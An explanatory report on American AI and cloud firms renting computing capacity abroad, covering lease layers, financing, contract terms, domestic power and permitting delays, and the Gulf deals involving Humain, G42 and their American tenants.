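# Renting AI Compute Abroad: American Firms, Foreign Power and National Security

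## What is a cross-border compute lease, and how does one work?

A cross-border compute lease is a contract under which a firm based in one country rents AI computing capacity, or compute, in another. This capacity consists mostly of specialised chips, which firms use to train and run AI models. American AI and cloud companies have signed a series of these leases, chiefly in the Gulf states and northern Europe, where they hope to get electricity sooner than at home. The leases matter for national security because the US government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, someone with access to the machines might copy the models on them, and a data centre abroad can come under attack, as Gulf sites did during the Iran war of 2026.

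The tenant is the firm that rents the computing capacity. The landlord is the firm that owns or operates the capacity and rents it out, and the host country is where the data centre stands. Some tenants are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Others are AI developers such as Anthropic, or smaller cloud firms such as Together AI of San Francisco. Many landlords are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as Nebius and the British company Nscale. In the Gulf, the landlord is more often a government-backed company, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain.

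The industry states the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) of power, or in gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 MW each. Some companies count only the "IT load", the power that the computers draw, while others count the whole site, including cooling. Companies also quote capacity at different stages, and a single project can have a different figure for each stage. Announced capacity is planned, contracted capacity has a tenant with a binding agreement, and operating capacity has chips that are running.

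### The layers of a data centre and their owners

A data centre for AI has four layers. The bottom layer is the land and its connection to the electricity grid. *The New AI Corridor*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists dedicated substations, access to high-voltage lines, water, fibre routes and long-term power contracts among the things an AI campus needs. The second layer is the building, with its cooling and backup power. The third is the racks of chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that do most AI work). The top layer is the cloud software that divides the machines among users and keeps their jobs separate.

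A substation or a building can last for decades, while a chip loses much of its commercial value within several years as faster ones appear. Leases differ largely in who owns the chips.

| Layer | Tenant's chips in a rented building | Chips rented from a neocloud | Capacity on a state-backed campus | Hyperscaler's own foreign site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Landlord | Neocloud, or a firm it rents from | State-backed firm | Hyperscaler |
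| Building and cooling | Landlord | Neocloud, or a firm it rents from | State-backed firm | Hyperscaler |
| Chips | Tenant | Neocloud | Usually the state-backed firm | Hyperscaler |
| Cloud software | Tenant | Neocloud or tenant | State-backed firm or tenant | Hyperscaler |

A tenant that installs its own chips in a rented building pays the landlord for space, power and cooling. The tenant buys the chips, which are the most expensive part, and decides what runs on them and who may log in. Neoclouds often rent space this way and then rent out the chips. Nscale (2025) described two sites where it does this for Microsoft, one in Portugal in the developer Start Campus's building and one in Texas that it leases from Ionic Digital. Microsoft's capacity in Portugal therefore depends on Nscale's arrangement with Start Campus as well as on its own contract with Nscale.

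In the second arrangement, the tenant rents chips that a neocloud has already bought and installed. The campus at Narvik, in northern Norway, is the best-documented foreign case. Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, put part of its land there into a joint venture with Nscale, according to Aker (2025). Nscale supplies the chips and Microsoft rents them. Ownership of such a site can change during the lease. In March 2026, about six months after Microsoft signed, Aker transferred its half of the venture to Nscale in connection with a funding round, according to Aker (2026).

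Leasing on a state-backed campus can look the same to the tenant, who again pays for chips that someone else has installed, but the landlord has a government behind it. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts the state oil company Aramco's stake at 49%. Humain borrows for grid works from another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund. The counterpart in the United Arab Emirates is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. When the American and Emirati governments announced their AI campus, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that hyperscalers would also use G42's chips there. The tenant of such a landlord is dealing indirectly with the government that grants the permits and controls much of the power supply. That can speed things up considerably, but a dispute over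 the lease could also become a dispute between governments.

None of this applies when a hyperscaler builds its own site abroad. The company then controls every layer, pays no rent and bears the whole cost for as long as the site lasts. Leasing lets it avoid that commitment. Khaleej Times' *How Tech's biggest companies are offloading the risks of the AI boom* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that neocloud contracts typically last three to five years, compared with decades for a company's own projects. It also gave an accounting motive for leasing. Companies record rent as a running expense, but they record a new data centre as a long-term capital investment, which can alarm shareholders.

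### From grid connection to first invoice

In the textbook order, a landlord secures a grid connection, signs an anchor tenant, borrows against the tenant's contract, orders chips, commissions the site and starts billing. In practice, landlords take some of these steps in parallel or out of order, and several projects have run into serious trouble as a result.

Nscale's project at Loughton, in Essex, for example, had a tenant and a chip plan before it had a firm date for electricity. The company announced the site in September 2025 as part of a package of contracts with Microsoft and planned to have 23,040 Nvidia chips there by the first quarter of 2027. British grid officials then told Nscale that they could not supply adequate power until the 2030s. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had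 terminated the agreement. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power.

Humain is taking the opposite approach. In November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund worth up to $667 million in total (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, the larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations, transmission lines and connections sized for as much as 1 GW of future computers. The smaller one, up to $293 million, pays for chips drawing about 25 MW. The grid is therefore sized for about forty times the computing capacity that the chip loan covers. Few private neoclouds could borrow on those terms, because most of that grid will earn nothing until tenants arrive.

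An anchor tenant is a customer large enough for its rent to support the financing of a site. Whether its commitment is binding matters as much as the size of the commitment. At Narvik, Aker (2025) announced a binding five-year agreement with Microsoft on 17 September 2025, worth about $6.2 billion, with capacity to arrive in stages from 2026. The next month Aker (2025) described the joint venture as "anchored" by that contract. A letter of intent is much weaker, and the capacity it covers is not yet contracted. In March 2026 Nscale signed one with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW and around 430,000 chips at its Monarch campus in West Virginia. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract* relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft withdrew that summer and that Anthropic would take the first of three planned buildings.

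Once the contract is binding, the landlord can borrow against the tenant's future payments. A young company with a customer as creditworthy as Microsoft can therefore raise sums that its own accounts would not justify. Nebius, which signed a contract of about $17.4 billion with Microsoft in 2025, planned to fund construction from the contract's cash flow and from debt secured against it, as Converge Digest reported. The sequence was similar in Norway. In April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had expanded its Narvik deal by more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin-generation chips, for delivery in 2027. Four weeks later Nscale (2026) announced $790 million of committed financing for the campus from a group of banks and the Norwegian export-credit agency Eksfin. The package also included an "accordion", an option to raise another $790 million for a further 115 MW, but the lenders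 had not committed to provide that money. Nscale had already arranged a $1.4 billion delayed-draw loan in February, according to The Next Web (2026). A delayed-draw loan lets the borrower take the money in instalments as building proceeds.

A compute provider that has signed a tenant may still lack financing. Nscale filed for a stock-market listing in New York in September 2026. Citing its prospectus, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports $103.4 billion in active and contracted customer commitments. Up to $44.6 billion of that came from agreements with Anthropic for which Nscale said it did not yet have committed financing.

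Chips are the largest purchase. When the data-centre company IREN signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025, it ordered GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, or 60% of the contract's value, as IREN (2025) announced. A landlord abroad may also need to wait for a US government export licence, which is required to ship advanced chips to many countries. Humain needed this approval before it could begin importing its first 35,000 American chips, according to Techstrong IT.

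The landlord then installs the chips, tests them and hands them over, usually in batches that the contracts call tranches. Nebius's contract has nine. Commissioning can go wrong, and Wheatley mentioned cooling leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire at one of Nscale's Norwegian sites. Billing for each tranche starts when its capacity becomes available, so the full rent may not be due until years after a contract is announced. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, about 0.14% of its $103.4 billion in customer commitments. Its net loss in the same period was $1.02 billion.

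### Contract terms and the division of risk

The public learns the terms of a lease mainly when the landlord is a listed company, because listed companies have to tell investors about contracts of this size. That is why the length and value of the Narvik deal are known. The most detailed terms come from Microsoft's contracts with Nebius, for a site in New Jersey, and with IREN, for one in Texas. Neither is a cross-border lease, since Microsoft is renting capacity in its own country. But both are neocloud contracts with the same tenant as Narvik, and they are probably the best available guide to what a hyperscaler asks for abroad.

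Humain discloses less about its deals. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It did not give a contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Together AI and Humain's joint statement on their shared project gives its size, 250 MW, and a revenue forecast, but not the contract length, payment terms or remedy for late delivery.

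The length of a lease determines who is exposed when demand changes. When a five-year lease ends, the landlord has to find a new tenant for a building and grid connection that may last decades longer. If the big companies need less computing by then, the smaller companies and their lenders take the loss, according to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times. The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal told the newspaper that risk pushed out of one place comes out in another.

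During the term, the main question is whether the tenant must pay for capacity it does not use. A take-or-pay clause, long familiar from energy contracts, requires it to. Newsquawk's *Anthropic to lease Nscale data centre for USD 45bln* describes the same pattern in large compute commitments, and notes that a fixed obligation puts the risk on the tenant's balance sheet while a flexible one leaves more of it with the operator. Microsoft's payments to Nebius depend on Nebius deploying the chips and keeping them available, so Microsoft appears to bear the risk of having too little work for them. Together AI, by contrast, will use Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia and pay Humain a portion of the resulting revenue, Techstrong IT reported. Under a pure revenue share, idle chips cost both parties money. Whether Together AI also owes a guaranteed minimum is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much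 of the risk Humain has taken on.

Prepayment moves both money and risk towards the start of a lease. TechInformed, summarising IREN's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that Microsoft pays 20% of each tranche in advance and is credited for it after month 24 of service. The prepayments total about $1.94 billion, roughly a year's rent and a third of the Dell order, so Microsoft in effect helps to finance IREN's chips. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius a larger share upfront, about $6.96 billion or 40% of a roughly $17.39 billion contract, and the rest in monthly invoices through October 2031. Microsoft pays the upfront money in stages as Nebius meets deployment milestones, which limits what Microsoft would lose if Nebius failed halfway through.

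The landlord bears most of the risk of late delivery. If Nebius misses an agreed date and, after a grace period, can neither deliver nor offer alternative capacity, Microsoft may terminate that part of the service, according to Nebius's filing, reproduced by the data site Equibles. Poor uptime can earn Microsoft service credits (deductions from the bill) or let it drop the tranche. IREN's contract has a similar termination right for missed milestones, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion AI Compute Deal With IREN*. The landlord must keep paying its own debts during a delay. IREN unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations to Dell, and CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, pays 10% or more on much of its borrowing, the New York Times found. A tenant that terminates still lacks the computers it needed, and service credits do little to make up for a delayed product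 launch or training run.

The Nebius contract's termination rights for other causes are more balanced. Either party may end the contract if the other commits a material breach and does not fix it within 60 days.

Ageing chips are a risk for whoever owns them. The investment writer Todorova raised this risk for buyers of Nscale's shares, asking how exposed the company is if chip values fall faster than its lenders assumed. The risk is small for a landlord that recovers its purchase price within the first lease, but a landlord that needs a second tenant has to find somebody who will pay a decent price for five-year-old hardware. The tenant's risk is milder, since it may still be paying the agreed rent for old chips while competitors install new ones. The parties can shift this risk by contract. In Louisiana, Meta rents a data centre from a financing vehicle on a series of four-year leases and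 can leave as early as 2033, but it promised enough cash to effectively repay the underlying debt, according to the rating agency S&P Global. A host government or its lenders could ask a foreign tenant for a similar guarantee.

Less is publicly known about how these leases treat war than about any of their other terms. Commercial contracts usually cover war with a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing while an event beyond its control prevents it from doing so. If a missile hit the building, the landlord would then normally owe no damages for the interruption, and the tenant would normally pay no rent for capacity it could not use. The harder questions are how long the tenant must wait before it may leave, whether it recovers its prepayment, and who replaces the chips if the insurance excludes war. Together AI and Humain addressed none of these in their joint statement,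 although they announced their project after the Iran war had disrupted data-centre work in the region. Humain says it has since made up the lost time, according to Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*.

### A worked example: Together AI in Saudi Arabia

Together AI's lease is one of the few for which the parties and the press have given a power figure, a chip count and a revenue forecast. The project is a new 250 MW data centre with 120,000 chips, and the two companies expect over $5 billion of "gross annualized revenue" in the first year. Humain planned to deliver the first 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the rest in 2027. The figures below therefore describe the finished site, most of which is still only planned.

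The calculation assumes that the 250 MW covers everything on the site, that the site draws all of it around the clock, and that revenue is exactly $5 billion a year. Dividing 250 MW by 120,000 chips gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. That is believable, since Nscale's plan for Loughton, 23,040 chips on 50 MW, works out at 2.2 kilowatts. Humain's October expansion, about 27,000 chips on 84 MW, comes to 3.1, and so does the abandoned Microsoft plan for Monarch, which was for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. At 3.1 kilowatts each, 250 MW would support only about 80,000 chips, so 120,000 fits best if most of them are of a type that draws less power. This project is easy to confuse with Humain's separate project with the chipmaker AMD, also of "up to 250 MW", which Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*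 described alongside Together AI's.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 120,000 chips supply about 1.05 billion chip-hours. To earn $5 billion in a year, Together AI would need about $4.80 per chip-hour if customers paid for all of them. Customers won't pay for every hour, and at 70% use the company would need about $6.80 per chip-hour sold.

By comparison, IREN expects about $1.94 billion a year from Microsoft for 200 MW of IT load, or $9.7 million per megawatt. The Saudi forecast is about twice that, at $20 million per megawatt, but the two figures measure different things. IREN's is wholesale rent from a single large customer, while Together AI's is what it hopes to collect from many customers for a finished service, before it pays Humain its share. Part of the gap may also be due to optimism, but it is impossible to say how much while the revenue split stays secret.

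Electricity is a small expense relative to revenue. Running 250 MW for a full year (8,760 hours) uses about 2.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an assumed price rather than a published tariff, the bill is about $110 million a year, or roughly 2% of revenue. If the 250 MW covers only the computers, and cooling and other losses add 30%, the bill would rise to about $142 million. Doubling the price to 10 cents would raise the original bill to about $220 million, still under 5% of revenue.

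The chips cost far more than the power. IREN's order with Dell comes to $29 million per megawatt, and at that rate equipment for 250 MW would cost about $7.3 billion, or $1.45 billion a year over five years. This is a rough estimate, since Humain buys several makes of chip and has not published its prices. On this estimate, the hardware costs about thirteen times as much as the electricity, so a site with chips installed but no power loses far more in a month than cheap electricity could save it.

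## Why do American firms look abroad for power?

Delays at home are the usual explanation for why American firms look abroad for power, but money, customers and local laws matter too. A company that wants several hundred megawatts in the United States may wait years for a grid connection, and it also needs permits, scarce electrical equipment and a community willing to accept the site. The United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to build a data centre, so these delays explain some foreign leases better than others.

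### The obstacles at home

Before a data centre can run on grid power, a utility has to study whether its lines can carry the new load, and often has to build more. In several American metropolitan areas this now takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Part of the delay comes from the number of requests. By June 2026, developers had asked for more than 1,000 GW of connections for data centres and other large users. In April the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing over 410 GW, nearly five times the highest demand in the state's history. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, regard 311 GW of data-centre demand there as "phantom". Grid operators still have to process speculative requests, which slows the serious ones.

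New power stations also have to queue to connect to the grid. In 2024, plants of more than 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval to connect and took another 35 months to begin operating, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

Equipment is also slow to arrive. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between long-distance lines and users, take more than two years on average in North America and sometimes five. Before the pandemic the wait was one year. Companies that try to avoid the grid by generating power at their own site, known as behind-the-meter power, also face delays. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues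 found that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favours companies with plenty of cash.

Permits can hold up even a well-funded project. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to run a campus in New Mexico on two gas plants, and the permit applications listed each plant's emissions as just under the threshold for stricter pollution rules. State officials found that both plants could exceed it, and they ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas, but the state refused to let the new pipeline cross its land. In June, Oracle still promised investors delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

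Local opposition grew quickly in 2026. Many towns and counties passed moratoriums, temporary bans on new data centres that most often last a year. A research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia counted more than 300 in force across 45 states in early November (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). The lab found that local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. A federal law of 3 December speeds up federal permits for infrastructure, but it will do little about local opposition because data centres rarely need a federal permit.

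Several states have gone further. In July New York became the first to impose a statewide freeze, which lasts a year and covers new sites of 50 MW or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Texas matters more because it is the largest American market. In August Governor Greg Abbott stopped grid approvals until the state had audited every data centre waiting to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In September he extended the halt to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The extension also affects data centres that plan to generate their own power on site, because gas turbines need those permits.

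So far these measures have delayed much less capacity than their number suggests. In October SemiAnalysis found that about 21 GW of data centres were planned in areas with moratoriums, but that only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). It expected 38 GW to come online in 2027. Most of the bans did not apply to the site or the permit in question, or would expire before the project needed approval. However, the 2.3 GW excludes any delays from the Texas permit freeze, and SemiAnalysis expects Texas to account for almost 30% of the capacity added nationally in 2028. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze there the biggest single risk to their forecast. ERCOT aims to file its audit on 10 December, but the state would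 still have to decide whether to resume issuing permits.

Other estimates of delay are much higher. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 to be delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline seems to track mostly large public announcements, many from inexperienced developers with no equipment on order. SemiAnalysis sells its own forecasts to investors, so it has an interest in discrediting cheaper ones, but it supports its argument with satellite images and permit filings for individual sites.

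The moratoriums also came too late to explain the earlier foreign deals. Microsoft signed its Narvik deal in September 2025, well before the wave of local bans. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a rush of American data-centre deals in the Gulf. The researcher Konstantin Pilz attributed the rush to a "power crunch" in the United States. Local opposition is a more plausible motive for leases signed in 2026, such as Together AI's in Saudi Arabia.

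### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to estimate the financial cost of delay. They modelled a hypothetical 100 MW data centre, owned by a hyperscaler and filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Finland, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, South Korea and Australia. For each country they estimated what the site would cost to build, equip and run, what tax it would pay, and what it would earn over twelve years. They assumed that each chip earns $10 an hour at first and that customers use it 70% of the time.

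The cash flows were then discounted at about 6% a year, so that a dollar received a year later counts for about 6% less. Adding an estimate of what the site would still be worth after the twelve years gives its life-cycle value, roughly $10 billion in the United States. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the US site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
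| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

A year's delay costs about $550 million in the paper's rounded figure, more than a doubling of the electricity price would cost. At full capacity the site would take in nearly $200 million a month, so the delay postpones up to $2.4 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller because the owner still gets twelve years of revenue, starting a year later, and can also delay buying the chips. Simple discounting gives nearly the same answer, since $10 billion delayed by a year at 6% is worth about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million.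 The main result therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, a year's delay would cost about half as large a share of the site's value.

The true cost may be higher, for two reasons discussed in the paper. First, a company that has borrowed to build must pay interest while the site stands idle. This is a limited problem today because chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but it would get worse if buyers had to accept chips on fixed dates and store them in warehouses. Second, for companies that develop their own models, less computing power now can mean weaker models later, then fewer customers, less revenue and poorer tools for building the next generation. These losses are hard to price, and they probably explain why executives care so much about delays of a few months.

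Most other costs are small or vary little between countries. Chips and related equipment make up 70% to 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's base case for the United States. A Wall Street analyst told the authors that a site with available power will find customers "whatever the power costs".

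### Where building is fastest

Time to power is the period from project approval, when a developer has its main permits and a source of electricity, until the first chips run. It is an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries studied fall between two and three years. The figures average sites that wait for a grid connection, which take 30 months in the United States, with sites that start on their own generators, which take 18.

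Because time matters so much in the model, the ranking by value follows speed fairly closely. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. If American projects took nine months less, the United States would lead. If they took a year longer, it would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. These results are for peacetime, and the effects of the Iran war are modeled separately.

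These rankings are fragile, partly because the estimate for the UAE rests largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Confidence in the timelines outside the United States is only moderate to low, and a gap of two months between first and second place is well within that uncertainty. The model also assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country. In January 2026, cloud prices in most of the countries were within 10% of each other. But in the model a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's lead over the United States, so ordinary price differences could reorder much of the table.

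Another weakness of the American figure is that it assumes a favourable state. The example given is Texas, which stopped approvals two months after the figure was published in June. The measure would barely reflect a permit freeze anyway, because it counts time only after a project has its permits. If the freeze lasts through the next legislative session, which Barkin and colleagues considered possible, some Texas projects could be delayed by eight months to a year. Delays of that length across the country would push the United States down to about fifth place.

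### Does slow building at home explain the leases?

Shorter waits can't be the whole explanation. The United States ranks second of the ten countries in the model, and a company that cared only about the typical wait would have no reason to go to Britain, where projects take ten months longer. The model also leaves out Norway and Saudi Arabia, which host two of the best-documented leases.

A national average may be the wrong comparison, though, because a company chooses between particular sites, and the best American ones may already be taken. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power the company's biggest issue. A company in that position cares about how soon the next available site can start. It could build at home as fast as possible and still rent abroad, provided the foreign landlord already had land and a grid connection.

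This argument is stronger for small tenants. The biggest companies hold land in many places and can pay deposits for equipment years ahead. Together AI, which investors value at $8.3 billion, has far less to spend. Its 250 MW in Saudi Arabia is less than 1% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. According to Business Report, though, it would roughly triple what Together AI has now. A company of that size can struggle to get any new capacity even when America as a whole has plenty.

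### Other reasons to lease abroad

For a tenant like Together AI, capital may matter as much as electricity. The equipment for the Saudi site would cost roughly $7.3 billion, nearly as much as Together AI is worth. Because Humain buys the chips, Together AI gets computing capacity that it could hardly have bought itself. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Gulf governments have used their sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure. These governments can also speed up construction. Karen Young of Columbia University told MEED, in *Gulf seizes AI opportunities*, that the "concentration of funding and decision-making" in the UAE makes projects easier to permit and build. Because the same landlord offers both money and power, it is difficult to say which one a tenant came for.

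Cheap power is a weak motive for American firms to look abroad. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compared a 100 MW site in the UAE with one in the United States. Total costs were similar, and energy was cheaper in the United States. GovAI concluded that cost did not explain American interest in the UAE, and suggested subsidies, access to other business and a hedge against American delays as possible reasons. In Britain, industrial electricity costs about three times the American price.

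The price of power matters more to a company that rents out computing capacity at wholesale rates, as IREN does. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the model's American price, one megawatt of power for a year costs about $660,000. That is around 3% of the annual revenue per megawatt assumed in the Carnegie paper, but 7% of what Microsoft pays IREN.

A site abroad can also be closer to customers. OpenAI has said that Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with about half the world's population, according to Informa Connect. The benefit of being closer depends on the task. Brookings treats inference, the work of answering users' requests, as sensitive to network delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think those delays matter little for most current uses but expect them to matter more for robots and live translation. A signal in optical fibre takes about 32 milliseconds to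 travel 2,000 miles and back. The operator of an industrial robot might notice that delay, but someone already waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not.

Data-residency rules are a firmer reason. They require companies to keep or process certain data within a country, so data centres in Texas cannot satisfy them, however quickly they are built. A hospital or ministry under such a rule needs local machines even if they cost more and arrive later. The rules also limit what a single regional hub can do, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not meet another country's requirement for local processing.

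Keeping debt off its books gives a firm a reason to rent compute, but not to rent it abroad. Microsoft gets much the same benefit from its contracts with Nebius in New Jersey and IREN in Texas. The motive helps explain why there are so many landlords, some of which happen to have their power in other countries.

### Power leases and local-market leases

Companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a country, so outsiders have to infer them from the lease. The most useful question is whether the tenant would have accepted the same capacity in Texas, at the same price and on the same date. If so, it probably signed the lease to get power. The following evidence helps answer that question.

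| Evidence | Suggests a lease for power | Suggests a lease for a local market |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, or inference for users worldwide | Inference for users in or near the host country |
| Size | Far more than local customers need | In line with local demand |
| Site | Wherever electricity is available | Near cities and their networks |
| Substitution | Landlord may supply capacity from another country | Law or contract keeps the data in the country |

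Training is the clearest sign that a firm leased a site for its power, because a training run can take place almost anywhere. Size is another sign, and it is easier to check because companies usually announce it. A $6.2 billion contract in the remote town of Narvik is hard to explain by local demand. The Saudi project would triple Together AI's capacity, so it also looks too large for local customers alone, but Humain's money explains the project at least as well as its electricity does.

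Loughton looks more like a lease meant to serve the local market, because it is close to London and in a country where building is slower and power is more expensive than in the United States. Microsoft's reported withdrawal does not settle whether that was the purpose, because a site for British customers would also need electricity.

A lease's substitution clause would be the best evidence of how much the tenant cared about location, but these clauses are seldom public. If a foreign lease let the landlord offer alternative capacity, as Nebius's contract does, and set no limit on location, that would suggest the tenant did not much care which country the machines were in. The purpose of a site can also change during the lease. The Carnegie paper assumes that new chips start out on training and move to inference as they age, so a data centre rented for its power could end up serving the region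 around it.

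## What have American firms rented in the Gulf?

By December 2026, American firms had announced plans to use about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most of which does not exist yet. About half of that is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The rest comes from agreements with Humain. The total excludes a large Amazon project in Riyadh, which has no published power figure.

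The companies call almost all of these deals partnerships, whatever the American firm's role. Some American firms, such as Together AI, are tenants. Suppliers such as Nvidia get paid for their equipment even if it later sits idle. Investors earn a return only if the site they fund finds customers.

| American firm | Role | Landlord or partner | Planned size | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
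| Together AI | Tenant, shares revenue | Humain | 250 MW, 120,000 chips | Over $5 billion a year in expected revenue | Announced August 2026, most chips due in 2027 |
| xAI | Joint developer and likely tenant | Humain | 500 MW, Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | Announced November 2025 |
| Luma AI | Tenant | Venture of Humain, AMD and Cisco | 100 MW, AMD chips | Not disclosed | Announced November 2025 |
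| Amazon | Operator and investor | Humain | Up to 150,000 chips | Over $5 billion, jointly with Humain | Announced May 2025, enlarged November 2025 |
| Unnamed customer | Tenant | Humain | 50 MW, Nvidia chips | Not disclosed | Due June 2027, subject to a final agreement |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operators and likely tenants | G42 | 1 GW, Nvidia chips | About $30 billion to build | First 200 MW built, commissioning begun |

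### Together AI's agreement with Humain

Together AI and Humain announced their agreement on 31 August 2026 at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh. Together AI runs open-source AI models for more than a million developers, who would otherwise need their own chips. Humain will supply the data centre and chips, while Together AI will bring its software and customers and share the revenue.

Vipul Ved Prakash, Together AI's chief executive, gave American opposition to data centers as a reason for the deal. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* quotes him telling the New York Times that cancellations and moratoriums were making American capacity "even more constrained". The joint statement from Together AI and Humain, which doesn't mention the moratoriums, describes Saudi Arabia's power supply as a key advantage and also cites the country's fast connections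 to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

The two companies announced a new building, but the first 7,000 chips were due by November, less than three months later. That is too little time to build a data centre, so Humain presumably meant to install them at a site it already had. They would need roughly 15 MW, based on the new site's average of about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. The companies' statement refers to "data centers throughout the Kingdom", which is consistent with using another site, and Techstrong IT reports that Humain is developing sites in Riyadh and Dammam. The other 113,000 chips, 94% of the total, depend on construction and deliveries in 2027. The companies did not name the chips' maker but stressed that Humain uses several.

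### Humain's other American customers

Humain's largest announced project with an American AI developer is a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Musk presented it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), xAI plans to develop the site with Humain and fill it with Nvidia chips. That leaves open which company will own the chips and whether xAI will pay rent. The project is very large for the region, since Techstrong IT puts all data-centre capacity in the Middle East at about 400 MW at the end of 2025. Humain expects its Riyadh and Dammam sites to reach only 250 MW between them by early 2027, so if the xAI project goes ahead at full size, most of its capacity will have to come after that.

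Luma AI, a start-up that makes video-generation models, became the first customer of a joint venture between Humain and two American companies, the chipmaker AMD and the network-equipment maker Cisco. EnterpriseAM reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Reuters the venture would begin with a 100 MW data centre for Luma AI. AMD and Cisco are partners in the venture as well as suppliers to it, so they lose more than a normal supplier would if customers fail to appear.

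In 2026 AMD announced that the venture's first systems in Saudi Arabia had gone live and that Humain was renting them out for training and inference. These systems use AMD's MI355X chip, while the plan for Luma AI called for the newer MI450, so the launch probably does not mean that Luma AI has its 100 MW. The partners' next phase, of up to 250 MW, should start to come online in the second half of 2027, and they are aiming for 1 GW by 2030, according to Fierce Network.

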